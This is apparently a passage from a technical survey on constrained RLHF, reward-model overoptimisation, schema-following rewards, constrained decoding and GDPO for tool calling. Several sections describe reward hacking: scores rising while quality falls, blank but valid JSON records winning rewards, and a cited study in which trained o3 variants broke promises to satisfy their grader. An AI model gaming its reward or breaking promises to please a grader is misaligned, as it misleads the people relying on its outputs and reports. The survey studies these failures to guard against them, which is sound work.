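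These results are mostly of historical interest, since the models are far weaker than current ones, but the set-up is still used. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a follow-up dataset, again found that separate preferences with a Lagrangian produced better models than a single preference. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the Safe RLHF objective and one of the project's reward models as a test case.

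### Holding a reward at its useful level

Rewards can also need limits, because a reward model only approximates human judgement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) showed that raising a reward model's score beyond some point makes the responses worse. For example, training on a courtesy score for supplier notes might at first make the notes more polite and later fill them with long apologies.

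Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) call this turning point the proxy point and use it as a threshold in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched the real next line. The other was 1 if a classifier found the same intent in both lines, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise. They measured "true" quality by averaging six other text metrics, three for overlap with the real line and three for diversity.

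To find the proxy points, Moskovitz and colleagues first trained the model on each reward alone, with five random seeds per reward. Quality rose and then fell in both cases. But the two rewards are correlated, so the best level of one depends on the level of the other. They therefore fitted a surface to all the measurements, with quality as a function of both rewards, and took its highest point, which was at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

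Their best method keeps the model as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while requiring both rewards to equal their proxy points. An equality constraint needs a multiplier that can be negative, so they kept each multiplier between −1 and 1. The model earns reward for raising METEOR when the score is below 0.23 and for lowering it once the score is well above 0.23.

Moskovitz and colleagues found that this method ended training with higher quality than ordinary PPO, whose weights they had tuned over the same number of preliminary runs. It was also more stable when they trained for three times as long. Lowering the thresholds by 10% sped up early progress but reduced final quality, and raising them by 10% also reduced quality. A variant that required each reward only to reach its proxy point did almost as well, although the intent score kept rising past 0.48. Another variant maximised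 the rewards with the proxy points as upper limits and did worse, which they attribute to unstable training.

Finding the thresholds took ten runs. An alternative search adjusted them during a single, longer run. With a third reward added, this search still outperformed PPO while using about a third of the total training steps. But few pairs of thresholds were achievable in the main experiment, so the search may have started close to a good answer.

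Moskovitz and colleagues used the same quality measure to choose the thresholds and to evaluate the final models. They selected it because it showed overoptimisation clearly, not to model human preferences. The experiment therefore shows that constraints can hold a reward at a useful level once someone has found that level, and finding it requires at least occasional access to the real objective. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a reward model based on a language model, repeating the search for the proxy point several times and using the most conservative result.

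### Training between multiplier updates

Both methods update the policy and the multipliers together, so the policy may still be oscillating when training ends, as in the robot experiments. *One-Shot Safety Alignment*, discussed under "When a weighted reward can replace a constraint", avoids this by calculating the best multiplier first and then training the model once. But the trained network only approximates the ideal policy for that multiplier, so it can miss the limit.

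Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, combine the two approaches. Their algorithm, CAID, repeats three steps:

1. Sample responses from the current model and measure how much its average safety score has improved over the original model's.
2. Adjust λ in the usual way, raising it if the improvement is less than the required amount b.
3. Train the model on the reward plus λ times the safety score, and return to step 1.

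In theory, step 3 finds the best model for the current λ. In the experiments, it was one pass through the data with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reinforcement learning loop. The first λ came from the one-shot calculation.

Zhang and colleagues proved how close the result comes to the best policy over all distributions. Let ν measure how well the network can imitate an arbitrary policy, with 0 meaning perfectly. If M bounds the scores and β is the weight of the drift penalty, the average safety score differs from the ideal policy's by at most

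2 · √(L · (M + β + Mλ) · ν),

where L depends on the curvature of the dual function. With M = 1, β = 0.1, λ = 2, L = 1 and ν = 0.01, the bound is about 0.35. Because of the square root, ν has to shrink a hundredfold to make the bound ten times smaller. Zhang and colleagues derived a similar bound for one-shot training, and at equal multipliers it is at most half as large. The case for repeating the steps therefore depends on the experiments.

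The first test of CAID used Alpaca-7B and the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, with target safety improvements from 3 to 9 points in one-point steps. CAID came close to each target, while one-shot training tended to fall short of the small targets and overshoot the large ones. CAID also produced more helpful models at a given level of safety. In a second test, with limits on both harmlessness and humour, it roughly met 14 combinations of targets. The gain in helpfulness fell from 1.11 points when both targets were 0.2 to −0.02 when both were 1.0.

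The main results come from the same scoring models that guided training, so they show that CAID controls the scores accurately but not that it makes the model safer.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the simultaneous updates but modifies them so that the final policy converges, not just the average over training.

### Guarantees with a stated confidence

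Even a method that converges can exceed the limit, because it estimates the average cost from a sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test that the model must pass before release. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains on the rest under a stricter constraint, which adds a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to its average. It then scores the trained model's responses to the unused prompts and calculates

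average cost + t · (standard deviation) / √m,

where m is the number of responses and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the total exceeds the threshold, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. For a permitted failure probability of 10%, t is about 1.28. With 4,000 responses and a standard deviation of 8, the measured average must be at least 0.16 below the threshold.

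In 30 trials with a permitted failure probability of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of this would be about 4%. But every candidate passed the test, so the trials include no case of the test rejecting a bad candidate. In a further comparison with one run per threshold, HC-RLHF met all five limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12.

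The guarantee covers the average learned score on prompts like those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues left out the two label terms that Dai and colleagues used to set the zero point. Without them, shifting every cost by the same amount leaves the comparison loss unchanged, so that loss does not tie a score of zero to the boundary between safe and harmful. The same test would be more informative for an output contract, because a parser measures the property itself. Certifying a 5% limit with 2,000 records at the same confidence would require a measured violation rate of at most about 4.4%.

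Two methods from 2026 replace the limit on the average. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the whole distribution of the trained model's costs with that of a reference model. They line up each model's costs from lowest to highest and require the total reduction to be at least a set amount. The resulting models were less harmful than Safe RLHF's and about as helpful. However, the total counts only the places where the new model's cost is lower, so a model could meet the constraint while its worst 1% of responses became worse, unless the designer gives that part of the distribution more weight.

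*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) limits how many safety examples get worse during supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers without reinforcement learning. The loss may rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of these examples. Because a yes-or-no count gives no gradient, the method replaces it with a ramp that is never smaller than the count. At the paper's settings, the ramp is ten times the rise in loss, or zero if the loss fell. The constraint becomes another average, with a mean rise of at most 0.005, but falls count as zero, so improvements on some examples cannot offset damage to others. The method outperformed seven existing defences on three tasks in which half the training data was harmful. Its guarantee assumes exact gradients, but training estimates them from noisy samples.

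### When the score improves and the property does not

The weakness of all these guarantees is that the constraint limits the score, not the property it is meant to measure. At λ = 2, a rewording that lowers a note's cost score by 3 points raises the reward by 6 points, whether or not the note has become less rude. The cost model's accuracy on ordinary test data can understate the danger. Suppose 2% of the model's notes are rude and the cost model misses them. If those notes also receive high rewards, training will make them more common while the average cost stays within the limit.

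There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to do what it believes its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained versions of OpenAI's o3 on documents about what the grader rewards. A late version broke a promise 87% of the time if the documents favoured finishing the task and 9% if they favoured honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

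Models can game exact format checkers too (see "Training models to follow a JSON schema"), but a learned score also measures its target property imperfectly.

Safe RLHF is evidence that the problem can be managed. The share of responses that human labellers judged harmful fell along with the score, probably in part because each round collected new labels on the current model's responses. Keeping the cost model separate from the reward model also helps, because developers can check and retrain one without changing the other. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing the final system with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests, because a high reward-model score is not enough.

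Another approach is to limit how strongly training optimizes the score. Moskovitz and colleagues do this with their proxy points. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes warning signs that training should stop before quality collapses. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains the scorer to give low scores to the responses that a policy selects for their high scores, while still predicting the human preferences in its data.

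These replies are a problem for the advice to train to a stricter threshold. A safety margin only lowers the reward a little when a parser measures the cost, but when a model estimates it, demanding an average of −12 instead of 0 also pushes the policy towards unusual responses, for which the cost model may have seen few labels. Chittepu and colleagues checked their strictest limits with the cost model itself, so those results cannot show whether the responses became any less harmful. For the supplier notes, the company could have people label a few hundred notes from the trained model and adjust the threshold until the rate of rude notes is acceptable. It would need new labels after each round of training, because the relationship between score and rudeness may have changed.

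*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* points out that human labellers sometimes choose responses that only appear to match what they want, a kind of error its experiments do not capture.

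## Training models to follow a JSON schema

For exact formats such as JSON, most developers add a format term to the reward and choose its weight by hand. The pattern spread after January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. R1's training combined a reward for correct answers with a reward for keeping the reasoning inside set tags. *Think Inside the JSON* (Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova, 2025) copied the tag check to train a small model to turn manufacturing records into JSON. The code gives a reward of 1 if it finds a reasoning section followed by an answer section, and 0 otherwise.

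A model can produce two pairs of tags by luck, so it soon earns a reward for them on some attempts. It is much less likely to satisfy a long schema with nested fields this way.

### When almost every attempt fails

If every response in a group fails a pass-or-fail format check, GRPO has no reward differences to learn from. Before training, LLaMA-3.2 3B passed 8% of tests that required it to copy a string with special characters into a JSON record. At that rate, if every prompt were equally hard, about half of all groups of eight responses would contain no passing response.

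The 8% figure comes from SchemaBench, which Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*. They collected over 108,000 schema files from the web and kept the roughly 40,700 that were complete and valid, which average 17 levels deep. Some tests only require a record that fits the schema. Others add rules that appear only in a field's description, such as base64 encoding, or include special characters that the model must escape, because one unescaped quotation mark makes the whole record unreadable. GPT-4o, the best model in the comparison without schema training, passed 61% of the tests overall and 37% of the escaping tests.

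Schema Reinforcement Learning, a training method from Lu and colleagues, scores an output by the share of its tokens that are correct. If the output doesn't parse, the validator splits it at the error and checks the remaining content separately. Two invalid outputs can therefore earn different scores, and the higher-scoring one gets the higher advantage. The table shows the percentage of SchemaBench tests passed.

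| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Schema Reinforcement Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 28.5 | 56.5 | 72.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 36.5 | 60.6 | 79.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning needs valid records to imitate, while reinforcement learning needs only the schema and a validator. This put supervised fine-tuning at a disadvantage, because Lu and colleagues could not produce good records for complex schemas in large numbers, either with automatic generators or by prompting other models.

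The finer score accounts for only part of the gain. In a shorter test with the 3B model, a pass-or-fail reward raised the pass rate from 28.5% to 31.2%, and the finer score raised it to 35.6%. Keeping the pass-or-fail reward and adding "Thoughts of Structure", in which the model writes a comment about each field before filling it in, raised it to 44.9%. Standard JSON doesn't allow comments, so the receiving software has to strip them out.

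Training for the schema had mixed effects on other skills. The 8B model's accuracy on grade-school maths, with answers in JSON, fell from 95.9% to 90.9%, while its accuracy on harder maths rose from 85.6% to 88.0%. Supervised fine-tuning reduced accuracy on the harder maths to 63.8%.

Other graded scores are simpler. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) scores a record 1 if it satisfies the schema, 0.5 if it is valid JSON with missing keys or wrong data types, and 0 otherwise. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) gives partial credit for the overlap between the expected and actual keys. If the invoice model writes "amount" instead of "total", the two sets share two of four distinct keys, so the overlap is 0.5.

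Partial credit gives the algorithm something to learn from, but the average partial credit doesn't determine the violation rate, and neither does the average number of schema errors. Under the legal reward, a model that always leaves out a required key averages 0.5, and so does a model whose records are perfect half the time and unreadable the other half. The payment software would reject all of the first model's records but only half of the second's. The reward therefore needs a clear bonus for full validity, or the developers need to measure the violation rate separately.

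The legal reasoning method also switches off its auxiliary rewards during training and finishes with only the primary reward. Nothing in the reward then stops the format from deteriorating, whereas a self-adjusting multiplier would rise again if violations returned.

### Combining format and content

A format reward doesn't measure whether values such as an invoice total are correct, so most designs also score the content. Agarwal and colleagues score the model's record against a correct one by averaging the share of fields that match and the ratio of the two records' lengths. An answer that doesn't parse gets 0.

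*RL-Struct* (Hu and Wu, 2025) uses a reward that is the sum of five terms. Valid JSON and the presence of all required keys each have a weight of 1. Markdown formatting and overlap with the correct content each have a weight of 0.5, and the fifth term is a small penalty for unsuitable length.

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Bench*, multiply instead. Their task is to extract information from images into JSON. If m is the share of the correct record's fields that the model gets right, the reward is

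- −0.1 if the output is not valid JSON
- 0.8 · m² if it is valid JSON but breaks the schema
- m² if it satisfies the schema.

Squaring m gives more weight to improvements in records that are already nearly right. Multiplying by 0.8 when a record breaks the schema subtracts 0.2 · m², so the penalty is largest for records with the best content. A record that breaks the schema can still earn a higher reward than one that satisfies it if more of its fields are right. With 90% right it earns 0.648, while a record that satisfies the schema with 80% right earns 0.640.

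The next table applies the three formulas to simple cases in which the records have the right length. It leaves out Agarwal and colleagues' tag reward.

| Reward | Everything right | Valid, but every value wrong | Every value right, but does not parse |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Think Inside the JSON* | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| *RL-Struct* | 2.9 | 2.4 | at most 1.9 |
| *SO-Bench* | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |

All three rewards score a valid record full of wrong values above a record with correct values but a stray comma. This order is wrong for a payment system, because a clerk can repair the comma, while a wrong total goes through unnoticed.

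The effect in training is milder than it looks in the table. Once every response in a group parses, the validity term is the same for all of them and disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. The remaining differences come mostly from content. This may partly explain why Hu and Wu saw validity improve during the first 100 training steps and content improve later. They attribute this order to the larger weights on format.

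Hu and Wu also appeal to Ng and colleagues' theorem on reward shaping, but the theorem doesn't cover their format terms, because those terms are not differences of potentials.

Their experiments used Qwen3-4B, mostly to write recipes as JSON. Removing a term from the reward had a large effect on the property it measured:

| Reward | Valid JSON | Structural accuracy | Content score |
|---|---|---|---|
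| All terms | 92.1% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Without the validity term | 68.3% | 85.2% | 83.0% |
| Without the required-keys term | 90.5% | 45.6% | 85.0% |
| Without the Markdown term | 88.2% | 87.1% | 84.2% |

Without the required-keys term, the model wrote valid JSON that left out fields such as the cooking steps. On GSM8K-JSON, which asks for answers to maths problems as JSON, the full method reached a structural accuracy of 85.4%, compared with 58.2% for supervised fine-tuning. Structural accuracy evidently doesn't require the output to parse, since it was 85.2% in a test where only 68.3% of outputs parsed. The share of valid JSON on GSM8K-JSON was 88.9%. Validity stayed below 95% on all three of Hu and Wu's tasks, so none of the trained models would meet the invoice company's 5% limit. A fixed weight can't adjust to such a shortfall (see "Format adherence as a constraint in Constrained GRPO").

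In *SO-Bench*, supervised fine-tuning worked better than reinforcement learning. Starting from the same 3B model and using 14,000 examples for each method, Feng and colleagues raised schema validity from 58.7% to 72.0% with reinforcement learning and to 81.3% with fine-tuning. The share of correct fields rose from 45.6% to 47.1% with reinforcement learning and to 54.9% with fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on 50,000 examples added less than one point to either measure. Feng and colleagues suspect that a small model learns less from its own attempts than from the outputs of a much stronger model. They had such outputs, while Lu and colleagues lacked good examples, which could explain the opposite results. A company with thousands of past invoices and correct records for them would probably do well to start with fine-tuning.

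The right weight for a format term also varies widely. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) used a format reward of 0.1 for Qwen 3 and 5 for Gemma 4 on the same question-answering task. With Gemma, a high reward was necessary to reduce the risk of training collapse. Part of the fifty-fold difference may come from software that already steered Qwen towards valid JSON. A large format term can interfere with learning the task (see "Adding a format reward to a correctness reward in tool calling").

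### Harder schemas in 2026

Changing the learning algorithm can also improve schema training, as can a better reward. *DACA-GRPO* (Monsefi, Culver and colleagues, 2026) changed the algorithm for LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. Such a model starts with every position masked and fills in the tokens over many steps, in any order.

An existing JSON benchmark was too easy, since the model followed 88–96% of its schemas before reinforcement learning. Monsefi and colleagues built a harder one from real-world schemas, with scenarios and matching records written by GPT-5. Before reinforcement learning, the model followed 60.6% of these schemas. Two existing reinforcement learning methods, using a reward modelled on the one in *SO-Bench*, raised this to 69.4% and 72.6%.

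Both methods have to estimate the probability the model assigns to each response, because a diffusion model cannot calculate it exactly. The usual estimate predicts each token with all the others hidden, which works badly for JSON, where a closing bracket depends on an earlier opening one. Monsefi and colleagues also make predictions with only part of the response hidden, by default a quarter. They also give more weight to tokens from the steps that most improved the model's predictions for the rest of the text.

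Both changes together raised the weaker method from 69.4% to 81.1%. The better estimate alone raised the stronger method from 72.6% to 85.7%, the best result overall. These are the best scores over several settings, so they somewhat overstate typical performance. An ordinary language model already calculates the probability of a response exactly, so it would not benefit from the better estimate.

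### Blocking invalid tokens

Even at 85.7%, one record in seven breaks the schema. Constrained decoding takes a more direct approach. Before the model writes each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid record. It gives all other tokens a probability of zero and rescales the rest:

P_masked(token) = P(token) / Z for an allowed token, and 0 for any other,

where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose the invoice schema permits exactly three fields and the model has just written 118.50 as the last of them. It may add another digit or close the record, but a comma now has a probability of zero.

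Training can't guarantee that a language model will always follow a JSON schema, because the softmax function that produces its token probabilities never returns exactly zero, so invalid tokens always remain possible. The risk accumulates with each token. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error that makes the record invalid, a 300-token record fails about 3% of the time. Reducing failures to 1 in 100,000 records would require a chance of about 1 in 30 million per token.

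A format enforcer guarantees valid JSON only if the model completes the record. If a description field runs on until the model reaches its output limit, the record has no closing brace, even though every token in it was allowed. For this reason, the confidence calibration study could not guarantee valid JSON even with a format enforcer on Qwen 3.

The software must also support every feature of the schema. To test OpenAI's and Google's structured output services, Feng and colleagues had to cut their benchmark from nearly 1,800 examples to the roughly 1,200 whose schemas both services accepted. Even on those examples, validity ranged from 94.5% to 99.8% across six models. For four of the six, a plain prompt produced valid records more often than the service.

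A record can satisfy the schema and still contain wrong values. With prompting alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied the schema 97.7% of the time on the full benchmark but got every required value right in only 18.9% of records. The 18.9% figure is somewhat too low because the scoring rejected some correct answers that were worded differently.

Masking also takes time. In Hu and Wu's tests, the masking library Outlines produced 100% valid JSON at 15 tokens per second, while their trained model ran at 91. Newer systems reduce the delay by doing part of the work in advance.

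A mask can also change the meaning of an answer. Suppose a status field allows only "paid" and "overdue". For a late invoice, the model has a 40% chance of writing "overdue" and a 60% chance of starting with "pa". Without the mask, it would nearly always continue from "pa" to "past due", and only 5% of the time to "paid". The mask allows "pa" because "paid" is permitted, but then blocks "past due", so the model writes "paid" 60% of the time.

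*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that masked sampling generally produces a different distribution from sampling without the mask and keeping only the valid outputs. In the example, "paid" has a probability of 3% and "overdue" 40% without the mask, so keeping only valid outputs would give "paid" in 7% of cases. Calculating this distribution exactly requires the probability that each partial record will end up valid, which is usually impractical to compute.

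### Whether formats harm reasoning

Researchers disagree about how much a required format reduces accuracy. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier evidence. Zhi Rui Tam and others found in 2024 that models reasoned less well inside a JSON schema than in free text. Other researchers blamed the way masking changes the model's distribution, or proved that a restrictive grammar limits what a model can compute if it has no room to reason. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that the problem is worst for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. These models may need to write out intermediate steps, which a rigid schema forces into fields designed for software. In *SO-Bench*, structured output services also scored 1.7 to 5.1 points lower on content than plain prompts for all six models.

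Nguyen and colleagues defend the mask itself. They prove that if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the correct answer satisfies the schema, masking cannot make that answer less likely. The masked probability of the answer is

P(answer) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T),

where Z_t is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t. No Z_t exceeds 1, so dividing by them can only raise the probability or leave it unchanged.

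The late invoice is consistent with this result, because "overdue" has a probability of 40% with or without the mask. With the mask, the other 60% of records are all wrongly marked "paid". Without it, only 3% are, and the software rejects the remaining 57% because they are marked "past due". A rejected answer and a wrong one count as equally bad in the theorem, but a rejection is much safer for the company. Adding "past due" to the schema would solve this case.

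Nguyen and colleagues' experiments support the theorem. In one task, six models had to join the last letters of several names. They reasoned in free text, and a larger model then copied each answer into JSON. Using a mask in this last step to force the answer to be exactly four letters improved accuracy by 1.1 to 2.7 points for all six. Some of the gain came from the mask giving away the answer's length.

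Five of the six models were less accurate when they reasoned inside a JSON field than when they reasoned freely and a larger model copied the answer into JSON. For Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy was 71.6% with reasoning inside JSON and 88.8% with free reasoning. The larger model may have contributed to the difference. All the schemas had only one or two fields, so these results may not apply to a long invoice with nested line items.

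On this evidence, the mask does little harm to the accuracy of the final answer, but making a model reason inside the format often lowers it. Developers can avoid most of this loss by letting the model reason freely and turning the mask on only when it writes the JSON record. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a method that does this in a single response added fewer than 15 tokens.

### Training with the mask switched on

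Training can also be combined with masking, as in *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026), which applies the mask while the model generates its practice responses. Every response is then valid, so the sparse format signal is no longer a problem and the reward can mainly measure content.

The method doesn't need correct answers to train on. Instead, a frozen copy of the original model, running without the mask, scores each response in two ways. The direct score measures how likely the response is, given the input. In the late-invoice example, "overdue" would score well above "paid", so training would steer the model towards "overdue". The reverse score measures how well the frozen model could reconstruct the input from the response, which penalises records that leave out information.

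Tuccio and colleagues trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to translate into sign language notation, classify scientific abstracts, and extract names. The combined reward improved on masking alone in all nine combinations of task and model size, by 9.8 points on average. It added no computation when generating a response. However, a new grammar requires new training, and they trained each configuration only once.

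Training on either score alone could make the model worse. For the smallest model on the classification task, masking alone scored 0.384. Training on the direct score reduced this to 0.288 and training on the reverse score reduced it to 0.309, while training on the combination raised it to 0.394. Tuccio and colleagues found that the direct score favoured uninformative outputs.

### Valid records with nothing in them

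An invoice schema that requires two strings and a number will accept this record:

`{"invoice_number": "", "currency": "", "total": 0}`

If the reward measures only validity, this record gets the maximum score for any invoice. It is also short, which leaves few opportunities for mistakes. The model doesn't need to exploit a flaw in the parser, because the record satisfies the contract.

A content reward helps, but a heavy format penalty can still favor blank records on hard invoices. Suppose correct content earns a reward of 1, and on a long invoice the model gets the content right 30% of the time and breaks the format 40% of the time. With a penalty of λ per violation, attempting the invoice earns 0.3 − 0.4λ on average, and a blank record earns 0. The blank record therefore earns more once λ exceeds 0.75. A self-adjusting multiplier can produce the same result if it rises that high. The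 violation rate would then be very low, but the model would be returning blank records for the hardest invoices.

Content scores also have loopholes. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their measure counts how many of the correct fields appear in the output but doesn't penalise additional ones. If the invoice schema had an optional discount field, a model trained with this reward could fill it in every time, because a correct guess would raise its score and an invented discount wouldn't lower it. Agarwal and colleagues' reward closes this loophole by dividing the number of matching fields by the number of fields that appear in either record.

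The graph-based framework adds two checks. Simple rules test whether the values in each record make sense, and a stronger language model, told to ignore the formatting, gives 0 to answers that are empty, invented or contradictory. This judge has the weaknesses of any learned score, so it makes sense to use exact rules wherever possible. For invoices, a rule could require that the line items add up to the total. It would reject a total of 181.50 when the items come to 118.50, but a record with no line items and a total of zero would pass unless another rule required at least one item.

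## Adding a format reward to a correctness reward in tool calling

Developers who train a model to use tools combine format and content rewards with hand-picked weights, as they do for JSON records. GRPO then normalises the total, so a weight may not have the effect its designer intended. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA examined this problem in *GDPO* and proposed a change to GRPO.

A tool call is a request that a language model writes for other software to carry out. The invoice model might call a payment function like this:

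`{"name": "schedule_payment", "parameters": {"invoice_number": "2741", "currency": "EUR", "total": 118.50}}`

Liu and colleagues borrowed their set-up from ToolRL, an earlier project whose contract also covers the text around the call. The model must first put its reasoning inside one pair of tags. It must then write its calls inside a second pair, a message to the user inside a third, or both. The format reward is 1 if all the required fields appear in the right order and 0 otherwise.

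The correctness reward compares the call with a reference call and runs from −3 to 3. The payment call can get 5 points: one for the tool's name, one for the parameter names and one for each of the three values. If the total is wrong, the call gets 4 points and a reward of 6 × 4/5 − 3 = 1.8. The wrong value lowers the reward by 1.2, slightly more than a broken format, which lowers it by 1. In a call with ten parameters, a wrong value would lower the reward by only 0.5. How much format matters relative to content therefore depends on the length of the call, which a designer who gives both rewards a weight of 1 may not have intended. *TInR* (2026), another tool-calling method, also simply adds the two rewards.

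### Different rewards, equal advantages

Suppose the model writes two responses to a prompt, and each response can earn two rewards of 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives the responses advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the difference between them and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages are the same, and a response that earns both rewards gets no more credit than one that earns only one. (Liu and colleagues divide by G − 1 when they calculate the standard deviation. The formula used earlier for the invoice records divides by G and would give advantages of −1 and 1.)

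Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, or GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results.

| Total rewards | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages before the batch step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |

These sums tend to grow with the number of rewards, which would make the updates larger. GDPO therefore normalises them again, over all the responses in the batch. In a batch containing only the first two groups in the table, the advantages become ±0.55 and ±1.10, which keeps their two-to-one ratio. Some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge without this step.

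Earlier work had suggested similar conclusions. *MO-GRPO* (2025) showed that GRPO favours whichever reward varies most, and rescaled each reward by its variance. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proved in general that summing rewards before normalising gives different combinations of them the same advantage. *LightningRL* (2026) found that normalising each reward separately left far fewer pairs of responses with nearly equal advantages.

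If the total reward expresses the designer's goal, two responses to the same prompt with the same total should have the same advantage. GDPO also distinguishes between responses with equal totals in fewer cases than Liu and colleagues suggest. In one of their examples, three responses each earn exactly one of the two rewards, so every total is 1. Liu and colleagues state that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, but the two sets of normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel at equal weights.

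Separate normalisation also changes the penalty for a violation. GRPO divides the format and correctness rewards by the same number, so their relative weight is the same in every group. GDPO divides the format reward by its own standard deviation. In a group of 16, the format advantages of valid and invalid responses differ by 1.9 when there are eight violations and by 4 when there is only one. GDPO suits a strict contract because it penalises rare violations more heavily, but the penalty now depends on the group as well as on the designer's weight. Learned multipliers have a similar problem (see "Format adherence as a constraint in Constrained GRPO").

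Differences in the size of the correctness reward can disappear too. In a group of two, GDPO treats the worse call the same whether it has one wrong value or is completely wrong.

Unequal reward weights in GDPO take effect only if they are applied after normalisation, as Liu and colleagues do. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) points out that multiplying a reward by 10 before normalisation also multiplies its standard deviation by 10, so the weight cancels out.

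### The tool-calling runs

Liu and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps on 4,000 examples with known correct calls, sampling four responses per prompt. They repeated each run five times and tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard. The table shows the averages.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
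| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO improved both measures, though format compliance on the 3B model rose by only 0.6 points. Every trained model still broke the format on more than one in six outputs, so none would meet a 5% limit on format errors.

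Leaving out the division by the standard deviation seems simpler than GDPO and gives larger advantages for totals of 0 and 2 than for totals of 0 and 1, but the model trained this way never learned the format. Its correctness reward during training was about the same as with GDPO. Liu and colleagues attribute the format failure to instability.

The scales of the rewards may also explain it. The untrained model uses the correct format in 4.7% of responses, so about 82% of groups of four contain no correctly formatted response, and the format reward has no effect on them. In the other groups, the format rewards differ by 1, while the correctness rewards can differ by as much as 6. When all the responses in a group are equally correct, ordinary GRPO partly makes up for this by dividing by the standard deviation, which scales up format differences that would otherwise stay small.

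### When a lower weight changes little

Liu and colleagues varied reward weights in a different task, competition mathematics. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another of 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. They then reduced the weight on the length reward to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. We would expect this to produce longer and more accurate answers.

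Halving the weight had almost no effect. On the AIME mathematics contest, the share of answers over the limit went from 2.1% to 2.3% with GRPO and from 0.2% to 0.8% with GDPO. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25, to 4.9% with GRPO and 3.9% with GDPO.

They attribute this to the model maximising the easier reward first, almost regardless of the weights. In a run with a 1.5B model, both GRPO and GDPO reached the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered better with GDPO. With GRPO, it declined again after about 400 steps and the longest response in each batch grew sharply, although the average length reward stayed near its maximum.

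Some arithmetic makes the insensitivity less surprising. With a weight of w on length, going over the limit increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than w. This is impossible at a weight of 1. At 0.5, the extra tokens would have to add more than 50 percentage points, and they probably help that much on few problems. Weights of 1 and 0.5 should therefore lead to nearly the same behaviour, just as every multiplier above 0.35 selects behaviour B in the invoice example. (GDPO's normalisation shifts the exact thresholds.) A designer who tries only two or three weights could conclude that the weight doesn't matter. A finer sweep can map the whole trade-off (see "Tracing the trade-off frontier with reward weights").

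### Paying one reward only after another

Liu and colleagues' remedy is a gated reward, which rewards one property only if the response also has another. They gave the length reward only to correct answers. This changes the comparison most on hard problems. Suppose the model solves a problem 10% of the time with a short answer and 30% of the time with a long one. With both weights at 1, the plain sum gives the short answer 1.1 on average and the long one 0.3. With the gate, the short answer earns 0.2 and the long one still earns 0.3, so using more tokens now earns the higher reward. On an easy problem with success rates of 90% and 95%, the short answer still earns much more.

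The table shows AIME accuracy, followed by the share of answers over the limit. Before this training, the model scored 55.4% and went over the limit 85.6% of the time.

| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
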